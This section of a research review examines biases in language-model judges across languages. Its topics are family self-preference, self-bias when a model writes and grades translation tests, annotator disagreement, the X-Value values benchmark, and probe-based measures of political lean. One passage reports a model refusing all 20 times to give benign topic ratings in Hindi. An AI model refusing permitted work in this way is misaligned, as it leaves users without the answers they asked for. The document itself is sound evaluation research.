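### Why the pooled results don't show an interaction

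The abstract of *PRIMEAPE* states that the judges' biases vary across criteria and languages. The paper gives figures by language for the biases toward the first answer and toward longer answers, but not for family preference. Each figure in the table above covers either English or the six other languages together.

Pooled figures show the preference in multilingual data, but not how it varies by language. Claude's 7.6 points could be roughly the same in every language, or about 15 in half of the data and zero in the rest. Only an uneven preference would distort a comparison of languages, because an equal one cancels out.

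GPT-4o-mini's preference seems to shift by 17 points between English and the other languages, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4's responses in English and its own responses in the other languages. The English set also includes 105 instructions that the other languages lack, so the tasks differ too.

Mikhailov and colleagues have released the benchmark, so other researchers could rerun the judges and calculate the preference for each language, but they would need more data to learn much from it. Claude's pooled figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. With the 200 pairs available in Hindi or Urdu, the margin would grow to roughly five points, and for the difference between those two languages to about seven, which is as large as the preference itself. Some of the controls also hardly function in Yoruba, so a preference that is the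 same in every language could appear to change there.

### Most multilingual studies use one judge

Few studies are set up to detect such an effect. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, from July 2026, found that many of the 33 papers it examined relied on a single judge. The search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive up to November 2025, so it will have missed some studies.

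According to the survey's list, 26 of the 33 papers used an OpenAI GPT model as a judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. Six covered more than ten languages. The survey finds that researchers tend to trust judges too much. It counts a judge as checked if researchers compared its verdicts with human or other reference labels in at least one language, which is a low standard for a study that covers ten languages.

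Two of the papers it excluded had avoided model judges, one citing models' tendency to favour their own output and the other citing their poor reliability in lower-resource languages. A study that uses a same-family judge in many languages has both problems. Adding judges from other companies would help with the first problem but less with the second, given that the judges in *PRIMEAPE* often made the same mistakes.

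### Human labels as a standard

Researchers usually check model judges against human annotators, but annotators often disagree with each other. In *PARIKSHA*, two annotators gave the same pairwise verdict about 70% of the time. If a judge also agrees with annotators about 70% of the time, it may be as good as another annotator, or it may be making different mistakes that are hidden by the disagreement among annotators. With three human verdicts per item, researchers can at least measure that disagreement.

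In *PRIMEAPE*, only one annotator labelled each pair. A colleague or the project lead then reviewed the label, which can catch errors but isn't an independent second opinion. The paper therefore can't report how well its annotators agreed, or how close Gemini's scores come to the level of agreement between humans.

Because only one annotator judged each pair, it is also hard to separate a language community's norms from one person's habits. Fifteen people covered seven languages, an average of about two per language. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, and the benchmark uses the same instructions and the same five models to write answers in both. But the annotators rated overall quality a tie in 2.0% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs. The models' answers may have been more equal in quality in Urdu, but it is at least as likely that the Urdu annotators were less willing to pick a winner.

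Norms probably also differ between languages. Annotators preferred the longer answer 77% of the time in Hindi and about 54% of the time in Spanish. Hindi readers may value thoroughness more, or the longer Hindi answers may have been better. Whatever the reason, a judge that favored longer answers equally in both languages would seem biased in Spanish but not in Hindi. Watts and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to prefer friendly answers in everyday language. If speakers of another language expect more formality, they could fairly score the same answer lower.

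For a comparison of languages, what matters is whether the human standard shifts between them. When researchers estimate a judge's language bias by subtracting human scores from the judge's scores, they get

measured difference in bias = true difference in bias + difference in annotators' strictness

Human annotators scored GPT-4o 2.4 points lower in Odia than in Hindi, while GPT-4 gave it the same score in both, so GPT-4 seems to be 2.4 points more generous in Odia. If the Odia annotators were one point stricter than the Hindi annotators, the true figure would be 1.4. Having bilingual annotators score both languages would reduce this uncertainty, although they too may apply a different standard to each.

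Annotator strictness is less of a problem when the question is whether family preference varies by language. The same Odia speakers score both the models from the judge's family and the unrelated models, so being a point stricter overall lowers both sets of scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap does change if the annotators are stricter about something that one family does more than others, such as writing long answers.

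## Models that judge their own translations

Annotators are hard to find for lower-resource languages, so developers sometimes have a model both write and grade a translation test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, examined what happens when that model also takes the test. For translation into English, the models nearly always ranked themselves higher than their rivals ranked them, but the effect almost disappeared for translation out of English.

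### Three roles for one model

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all since superseded. They translated into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. All three translated every text, while one of them also took on one or both of the other roles:

- As test writer, the model wrote 200 texts for each direction. MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored the translations.
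- As judge, it gave each translation a score from 1 to 6. People had written the 200 source texts, which came from the public dataset FLORES-200.
- In the combined role, it wrote the texts and scored the translations.

For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations by score, then averaged each model's ranks. They calculated self-bias as

bias = average rank when the model itself fills the role − average rank when each of the other two fills it

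The table shows the average ranks for Bemba to English in the combined role. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative figure means that a model ranks better when it is the judge.

| Translator | Gemini writes and scores | GPT-4.1 writes and scores | Claude writes and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's bias is 1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93) / 2, or about −0.62. Gemini's is about the same, and it could not have been larger, because Gemini ranked itself first or joint first on almost every text.

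### Rivals as the standard

This calculation treats the two rivals as neutral, but they may favour themselves too. GPT-4.1 has a bias of −0.20, although its rank on its own test (1.18) is almost the same as on Gemini's (1.21). Nearly all of its bias comes from its lower rank on Claude's test, where Claude put itself first. When Claude ranks itself higher, GPT-4.1 ranks lower on that test, which makes GPT-4.1 appear to favour itself. Mikhailov and colleagues reduced this problem by using control judges from other families.

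Official human rankings could not have answered this question. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the main yearly comparison of translation systems, in which people judged 16 language pairs. None of the pairs involved Bemba, Luo, Aymara or Kurdish, and none had English as the target language.

### Do the two roles add up?

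The next table gives the average bias for the four directions into English.

| Role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scores the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues call the two sources of bias additive and conclude that combining them amplifies the effect. Adding the two biases would give −0.43, −0.68 and −0.40. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased when they filled both roles than when they only scored, while Claude's bias was stronger than the sum.

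The rows are hard to compare because the scoring-only test used different texts, as the researchers acknowledge. The first and third rows used the same texts, and replacing MetricX with the model that wrote the test increased the bias of all three models, though GPT-4.1's rose by only 0.05. To find out whether the bias from writing the test adds to the bias from scoring the translations, each model would also have to score translations of texts written by the other models.

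The figures for writing alone also depend on MetricX, which may not work well in these languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports the automatic scores that the WMT25 organizers published before the human results. It leaves out MetricX for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that the metric was reliable for languages with so little data. The same doubt applies to Bemba, Luo and Aymara.

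### How a test can favour its writer

In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with every text, which could encourage it to write only sentences that it can translate. When Xu and colleagues asked for the text alone, MetricX detected many more errors in translations of Gemini's texts and slightly more in translations of the other two models' texts. But the self-bias remained, averaging −0.44 across the three models for Bemba and Aymara without the reference and −0.42 with it.

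Of Gemini's 400 texts, 89 were broken and kept repeating the same short phrases. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word more than fifty times. GPT-4.1 wrote 23 such texts and Claude none. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini was better than the other two models at repairing Gemini's broken texts while translating them. Their percentages correspond to 12 repairs out of 89 for Gemini, 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude, and these differences are too small to show much.

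Repetition across texts seems to matter more. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Xu and colleagues compared the bias on each model's 50 most similar texts with the bias on its 50 least similar. Gemini's bias was −0.40 on the similar texts and −0.25 on the varied ones. Claude's went from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. More varied texts therefore help, but most of the bias remains. *Silencer* (2025), which studied tests with model-generated questions and answers, also found that the bias has several causes.

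### Into English and out of it

The direction of translation made a large difference. These figures are for the combined role.

| Direction | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| English to Bemba | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Aymara to English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| English to Aymara | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.07 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that English source texts give no model much of an advantage because all three write English with a similar range of vocabulary. The models' vocabularies differed far more in the lower-resource languages.

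That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also shrank when the models only scored and people had written the texts. For Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude, it was −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30 for translations into English, and −0.11, +0.05 and +0.10 for translations out of English. One difference was the language of the translations being judged. The models favoured their own translations into English but showed little or no preference for their own translations into Bemba and Aymara. A model's style may be easier to recognize in English, or the judges may know too little Bemba to favour anything consistently.

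The preliminary WMT25 scores also test judges on human-written texts. GPT-4.1 scored its own translations from English 0.4 points below Gemini's in Egyptian Arabic and 1.8 points below in Czech. Command A, an unrelated judge from Cohere, scored GPT-4.1's translations 1.1 points below Gemini's in Arabic and 0.4 points above in Czech. Relative to Gemini's translations, GPT-4.1 therefore scored its own 0.7 points higher than Command A did in Arabic and 2.2 points lower in Czech. At least in these two languages, GPT-4.1 shows no consistent self-preference, which fits the weak bias that Xu and colleagues found in translations from English.

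### Why the study left out high-resource languages

The study can't show that self-bias is worse in lower-resource languages, despite the Bemba results. Xu and colleagues chose such languages because the models score almost perfectly in the others, which leaves little bias to measure. From Chinese to English, Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and its rivals' 5.998. GPT-4.1 gave the three models averages between 5.980 and 5.987. Claude was stricter, giving itself 5.633 and the others 5.584 and 5.542.

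All three still gave themselves the highest score. Xu and colleagues say the bias is much smaller in Chinese than in lower-resource languages, but they compare scores for Chinese with ranks for the others. Ranks don't show how wide a win is, so they aren't on the same scale as scores. The near-perfect scores could also hide a preference as strong as the one in Bemba.

Bias varied among the four lower-resource source languages, although all the translations the judge scored were in English. Gemini's was −0.59 for translations from Bemba, −0.30 from Luo, −0.16 from Aymara and almost exactly zero from Kurdish. The published intervals for Bemba suggest a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance can't explain the whole range. This looks like a family-by-language interaction, but the models wrote different texts for each language, and the rivals' biases also varied.

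### Later versions judging earlier ones

Comparing two translations directly can reveal preferences that near-perfect scores hide. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FiRE* for two high-resource directions, English to Chinese and Russian to Chinese. For each direction, they collected about 1,600 pairs of translations made by six systems. Three annotators per direction picked the better translation, or marked a tie, on faithfulness, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality. The annotators' agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.57 and 0.81.

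Seven models then judged the same pairs. To look for family preference, the researchers measured how often the November 2024 version of GPT-4o chose translations by the August 2024 version, and how often Qwen 2.5 72B chose those by Qwen 2 72B. They compared these rates with how often the annotators and the other judges chose the same translations. Both judges strongly favoured their own line on the specified criteria in both directions. The results appear in a chart without figures, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

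Part of the gap between judges and annotators may come from ties. The annotators called a tie on style in 70% of the English-to-Chinese pairs, while GPT-4o did so about 1% of the time in a test of answer order. If the annotators split their remaining choices evenly, they would pick the GPT-4o translation in 15% of all pairs, while an equally fair judge that never calls a tie would pick it in 50%. Ties alone would then create a gap of 35 points if the comparison includes them. Comparing GPT-4o with the other judges is more informative because they also rarely called ties on style.

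Gao and colleagues suggest that models come to prefer their own patterns because they see so much of their own text in training, but they did not test this. They advise against judging a model's output with a model from the same family. Their results show that family preference is not limited to lower-resource languages or to English text. They tested only two translation directions, both into Chinese, so they can't show whether the preference is stronger in one language than in another.

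### A much smaller preference with less to interpret

A judge is less able to show favouritism when it can check a translation against a clear standard. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compared the original English with the back-translation and scored how much of the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5. For most sentences, the judges also had a written explanation of the meaning.

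On average, each judge scored its own developer's models 0.18 to 0.36 points higher than other models. Most of that gap reflected better translations. When Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two on the same sentence, the preference fell to 0.025 points. Google's judge had the largest preference, at 0.027 points, while Anthropic's was 0.007 and OpenAI's was about zero.

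On the harder half of the sentences, the combined figure was 0.034, higher than for any of the three judges separately. It probably includes differences in the judges' general leniency, so the true preference may be smaller. Burkert and colleagues point out that the method can't detect a bias that all three judges share. They also combined all 29 languages, so the average could hide a preference in a few of them.

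These judges never had to read Kinyarwanda or Tamil, while the judges in Xu and colleagues' study had to compare a Bemba text with its English translation. This difference may be one reason for the smaller preference, but the models and scales also differ.

But translating there and back can hide mistakes. If a model uses the wrong Kinyarwanda word and then translates it back as if it were the right one, the English shows no sign of the mistake, so a judge from any model family will miss it.

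### When the same error enters at every step

The same thing can happen when one model writes a test, translates it and judges the result. Suppose a model has learned the wrong meaning of a Bemba word. It may use the word wrongly in a test text, translate it in the same wrong sense and then, as judge, mark the translation as correct. A rival model that translates the word correctly may lose marks. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize or prefer its own style.

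All of these studies measured translation quality, so applying the lesson to labels for values is an inference. No such label is a better mark than another, but a shared misunderstanding could still affect them. A model that misjudges the tone of a Hindi phrase may make the same mistake when it writes the phrase and when it labels it.

In Anthropic's main comparison of languages, people wrote the users' messages, so Claude could introduce such errors only in its replies and its labels. In Anthropic's check with translated conversations, Claude could introduce them in the translations too if it also did the translating. A stiff Hindi translation and a label that overrates warmth would then be more likely to occur together, because the same misunderstanding could cause both. Their effects can cancel out in such a check.

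Researchers could test for this by having Claude, another company's model and a human translator each translate the same conversations, then having Claude label all three versions. If Claude's labels matched those for the English originals best on its own translations, shared errors would be a likely reason. Bilingual readers would then need to check whether Claude's translations had kept the tone.

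## Measuring values with human labels or without a judge

Native speakers can catch mistakes that a model repeats when it writes, translates and labels a text. The benchmark X-Value uses their labels to test how well models judge the values in an answer. Other researchers measure political lean or moral ratings directly, without a judge. Researchers have found differences between languages with both approaches, but haven't used either to measure warmth or rigor.

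### Native speakers' labels in 14 languages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced X-Value in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. It has 4,750 questions with answers in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Urdu and Vietnamese. They cover seven kinds of public issue:

- political power and the legitimacy of governments
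- national sovereignty and military security
- historical memory and national identity
- ethnicity, migration and social justice
- religious belief and freedom of expression
- gender equality and human rights
- public safety and bioethics

Each language has 50 items per category, except that Urdu lacks two categories and Vietnamese lacks one. The questions come from sites such as Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, so the sets are not translations of each other. Some answers come from the same sites. Models wrote the rest, including uncensored models that were more likely to produce objectionable answers.

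Annotators first decide whether an issue has a widely accepted standard. If it does, as with children's rights, the answer must uphold that standard. If it doesn't, as with the merits of different political systems, the answer must be even-handed and include more than one mainstream view. Annotators then check each sentence for false facts, insensitive comparisons, insults and dangerous advice. An answer that fails any of the seven checks counts as inappropriate.

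Two native speakers label each item, and a third settles their disagreements. If the two labels can't be reconciled, the researchers replace the item. Their description of quality control includes no kappa or other measure of how often the first two speakers agreed. Replacing the most disputed items makes native speakers appear to agree more than they do.

The labels are not fully independent of models either. To pass the quality check, annotators had to reject more than 95% of a set of answers that three models had all rejected. Five models then reviewed the answers that annotators had approved, and annotators rechecked any that at least four of the models labeled inappropriate. The models did not review the answers that annotators had rejected. Gemini 3 Flash helped select the items and review the labels, and was later one of the judges tested.

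### A rubric can make a judge too strict

Ten leading models of early 2026, most of them now superseded, judged the answers with two prompts. The first only defined what makes an answer appropriate, and the second added a rubric that had the judge apply the annotators' checks one by one. The table shows how often each of six judges' verdicts matched the human labels.

| Judge | Definition: appropriate answers | Definition: inappropriate answers | Rubric: appropriate answers | Rubric: inappropriate answers |
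|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 57.5% | 36.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 68.4% | 55.4% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.9% | 56.9% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.9% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 97.0% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 78.0% |

With the definition alone, all ten judges missed between 31% and 45% of the inappropriate answers. With the rubric, they caught more, but several also rejected many good answers, including GPT-5.2, which rejected 63% of the good answers.

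Overall accuracy ranged from 69% to 76% with the definition and from 74% to 83% with the rubric. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rubric helps, but the gain in accuracy depends partly on the share of answers that are inappropriate. Their figures imply that this share is about 65%, so a judge can gain accuracy by rejecting more answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.5%, while its Youden's J, which doesn't depend on that share, fell from 0.50 to 0.32. J also fell for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and rose for the other seven judges.

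These are real examples of the error rates in the earlier formula for yes-or-no labels. For a judge that flags inappropriate answers, sensitivity is its accuracy on inappropriate answers and specificity is its accuracy on appropriate ones. If 30% of a chatbot's answers were inappropriate, GPT-5.2 would flag 23% of all the answers with the definition and 73% with the rubric.

The judges were also much worse at the individual checks than at the overall verdict. With the rubric, their F1 was 81% to 87% for the verdict, but only 23% to 32% for spotting insensitive comparisons. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which is a concern for any study that relies on specific labels, such as Anthropic's 339 values.

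### Error rates that change with the language

With the definition, GPT-5.2 was 83.1% accurate in Spanish and 56.7% in Chinese. With the rubric, it was 68.3% accurate in Spanish and 79.1% in Chinese. The mix of answers may again explain some of this reversal. If the Spanish set has a larger share of appropriate answers than the Chinese one, a lenient prompt will do better in Spanish and a strict one in Chinese, even if the judge reads both languages equally well.

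The mix of appropriate and inappropriate answers could also explain part of a difference that Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comes from training data. With the rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 84.4% of the time in Urdu and Opus 4.6 only 74.6%. If half of the Urdu answers were appropriate, compared with 35% in the whole benchmark, the two models' overall error rates would give accuracies of 82% and 76%, which would account for about half of the gap.

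Comparing two judges with similar overall error rates is a cleaner test, because both judge the same answers in each language. With the definition, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro recognized 93.3% of appropriate answers and 56.4% of inappropriate ones, almost the same rates as GPT-5.2. If neither model's error rates depended on language, their accuracies would be within about one point of each other in every language, whatever the mix of appropriate and inappropriate answers. But Seed was 24 points more accurate in Chinese and GPT-5.2 was 11 points more accurate in French, so at least one of them must have error rates that vary by language.

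The published results by language do not separate appropriate from inappropriate answers, so each error rate is uncertain. As a rough illustration, suppose the French and Chinese sets both have the benchmark's overall mix, and GPT-5.2 accepts 92.3% of appropriate answers in each. Its accuracy in each language then implies that it catches 68% of inappropriate answers in French and 37% in Chinese. If a chatbot gave inappropriate answers 30% of the time in both languages, GPT-5.2 would label 26% of its answers inappropriate in French and 17% in Chinese.

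The researchers also examined the language and category combinations where each of four judges did worst. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly rejected good Urdu answers about gender and human rights. Some of these answers firmly opposed removing women from jobs, and Claude faulted them for leaving out conservative objections. Gemini 3 Flash made the opposite mistake in Indonesian, accepting answers that began by agreeing that destroying customary forests would make the country richer. These examples come from the judges' weakest areas, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

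Human annotators' standards may vary too. Japanese annotators failed answers that opened by granting "some merit" to a discriminatory claim, even if the answers later rejected it. Spanish annotators often passed answers that opened by acknowledging a biased question's framing and then corrected it. The Japanese openings may have conceded more, but the annotators may also have differed on what counts as politeness and what counts as agreement.

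X-Value could also help measure family preference, since GPT-5.2 wrote some of the answers and judged all of them. If the records show which model wrote each answer, researchers could compare how often GPT-5.2 wrongly accepts its own answers and other models' answers in each language.

### Measuring political lean with a probe

Wang (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured political lean without asking a judge for a verdict. Eleven models from five countries wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, some passages were in favour, some against and some neutral. Wang measured whether the neutral ones were closer to one side.

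The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the numbers for a passage, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing weights that give high scores to the passages in favour and low scores to those against. The fitted probe then scores the neutral passages. For example, if the passages in favour score 1 on average and those against score 0, a neutral passage that scores 0.7 leans in favour.

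Wang fitted a separate probe for each combination of model, language and topic. For example, a model's neutral Hindi passages on immigration are measured against its own Hindi passages for and against immigration. This removes much of the effect of the model's general style or of the language. No model has to decide what counts as neutral, so there is no judge to favour its own family.

Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variance in the neutral passages' position as the choice of model did. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical difference between languages was a little over twice the typical difference between models. The ratio alone doesn't show how large either effect was, because language could explain 50% of the variance and the model 10%, or language 5% and the model 1%.

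The models also shared much of the pattern. Wang recorded each model's lean on every topic in every language and correlated this profile with the average profile of the other ten models. The mean correlation was 0.61, so the others' average accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in a typical model's profile. Two individual models would correlate less, because averaging smooths out the differences between models. If all pairs were equally similar, the correlation between any two would be about 0.42.

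### What can go wrong with a probe

There are 2,464 combinations (11 × 16 × 14), with about 30 passages for each, including the neutral ones. Embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so with this few passages a probe can almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if it relies on accidental differences such as length or a favourite phrase. Its score for a neutral passage may then have little to do with politics. But these accidental differences should vary from model to model, so they can't easily explain a pattern that the models share.

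A more serious problem is that the two ends of the scale can move between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's English passages have a strength of +10 when they argue for a policy, −10 when they argue against it, and 0 when they are neutral. In another language, the opposing passages are weaker, at −4, and the others are unchanged. The midpoint is now +3, so the neutral passages at 0 seem to lean against the policy. If many models argue the same side more weakly in a language, they will share this error.

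Shared materials could have a similar effect. A loaded translation of a prompt would push all 11 models in the same direction. An embedding model that handles a language poorly might do the same if it processes every model's passages.

Using one probe for everything would instead make some scores hard to interpret. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which found signs of partisan lean by applying a probe to a model's internal activity, warns that the scores have a clear partisan meaning only in the version of the model used to train the probe. Separate probes avoid this problem, but each has its own scale, so a score of 0.7 in Hindi may not mean the same amount of lean as 0.7 in French.

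Wang also tested even-handedness by comparing how a model argues the two sides of an issue. In this test, 14.5% of the pairs of passages were graded as unequal, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance went the same way for all models. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, for instance if it argues both sides equally well but its neutral text favors one of them. Because this test relies on grading, a judge's errors could affect its result, unlike the probe result.

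### Does language matter more than the model?

The five-to-one ratio depends on which languages and models a study includes. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tested older models in English and four other Western languages, and found few differences between languages but many between models. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Prompt language mattered most on issues related to China, but the model's country of origin (the US or China) was a better predictor on American governance and foreign policy.

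Some models are also much more sensitive to language than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote on Swiss referendum questions in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave almost the same answers in all four, while Mistral and Llama models often changed theirs. The gap between a model's German and French answers was not significantly related to the gap between how German-speaking and French-speaking cantons voted, so a model that answers differently in French is not necessarily expressing the views of French speakers.

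The direction of a difference between languages can depend on the questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models two political tests in English, Spanish and French. On the Political Compass, all the models stayed in the left-libertarian region on average, but switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, some of which were nearly tied. The second test also showed differences between languages, but their direction and size did not consistently match those on the first.

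*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found something similar with multiple-choice questions in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass. But models given a left-libertarian persona stayed closer to the left-libertarian region than to the authoritarian right in every language. The study treats language as a source of measurement error, not as proof that models reason differently in each culture.

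### Asking models for their own ratings

An even simpler method is to have a model rate things itself. In an informal test from March 2026, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) rated topics from 0 to 100 for importance and benefit to society. Each model rated each topic 20 times in each of four languages.

When the prompt was in Arabic, the models generally gave lower ratings to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher ratings to religion, including Islam and Christianity. The shifts were broadly similar across both companies' models. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed little. Some of the shifts may come from small differences in meaning between the translated prompts.

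Sonnet 4.6, the judge in Anthropic's study, rated almost everything between about 60 and 70, but in Hindi it refused all 20 times. Comparing average ratings would leave out those refusals, the clearest difference in its behaviour between languages.

Ratings need no judge because the answer is already a number, but a model might not act on the values it rates highly. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with their responses to dilemmas in which two values conflict. Tradition and care for people close to oneself were more important in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity was less important for nine.

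That study did not compare languages, but the same mismatch could affect such a comparison. Claude might rate honesty equally highly in Hindi and Russian and still correct Russian speakers more often. The researchers also needed a judge to measure what the models did in the dilemmas, so they used GPT-4o to score the written responses. Its scores correlated with human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators' scores correlated with each other.

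### From political lean to warmth

The probe, questionnaire and rating results all show that a model's answers can change with the language even when no same-family judge is involved. This makes it more plausible that Claude also behaves differently across languages, as Anthropic's study reports. The results only weakly support the specific finding that Claude is warmest in Hindi, because a model can take different positions on abortion in two languages and be equally warm in both.

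Another test is to compare model families. If Claude's warmth in Hindi comes from training data or conversational customs that other developers' models also learn from, chatbots from OpenAI and Google should be warmer in Hindi too. If only Claude seemed warmer, the cause would more likely be something specific to Claude or to the way Claude judges its own replies. But finding the same pattern in every chatbot would not rule out language bias, because a judge that overrates warmth in Hindi would overrate it for all of them.

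A probe could avoid that problem. Researchers could have Claude write deliberately warm and deliberately rigorous replies to the same requests in each language, fit a probe to them, and use it to score Claude's ordinary replies. But the ends of the scale could still differ between languages. If Claude's "rigorous" Hindi replies kept polite phrases that its Russian ones dropped, its ordinary Hindi replies would score as less warm by comparison. Bilingual readers would have to check that the two extremes were equally far apart in each language.
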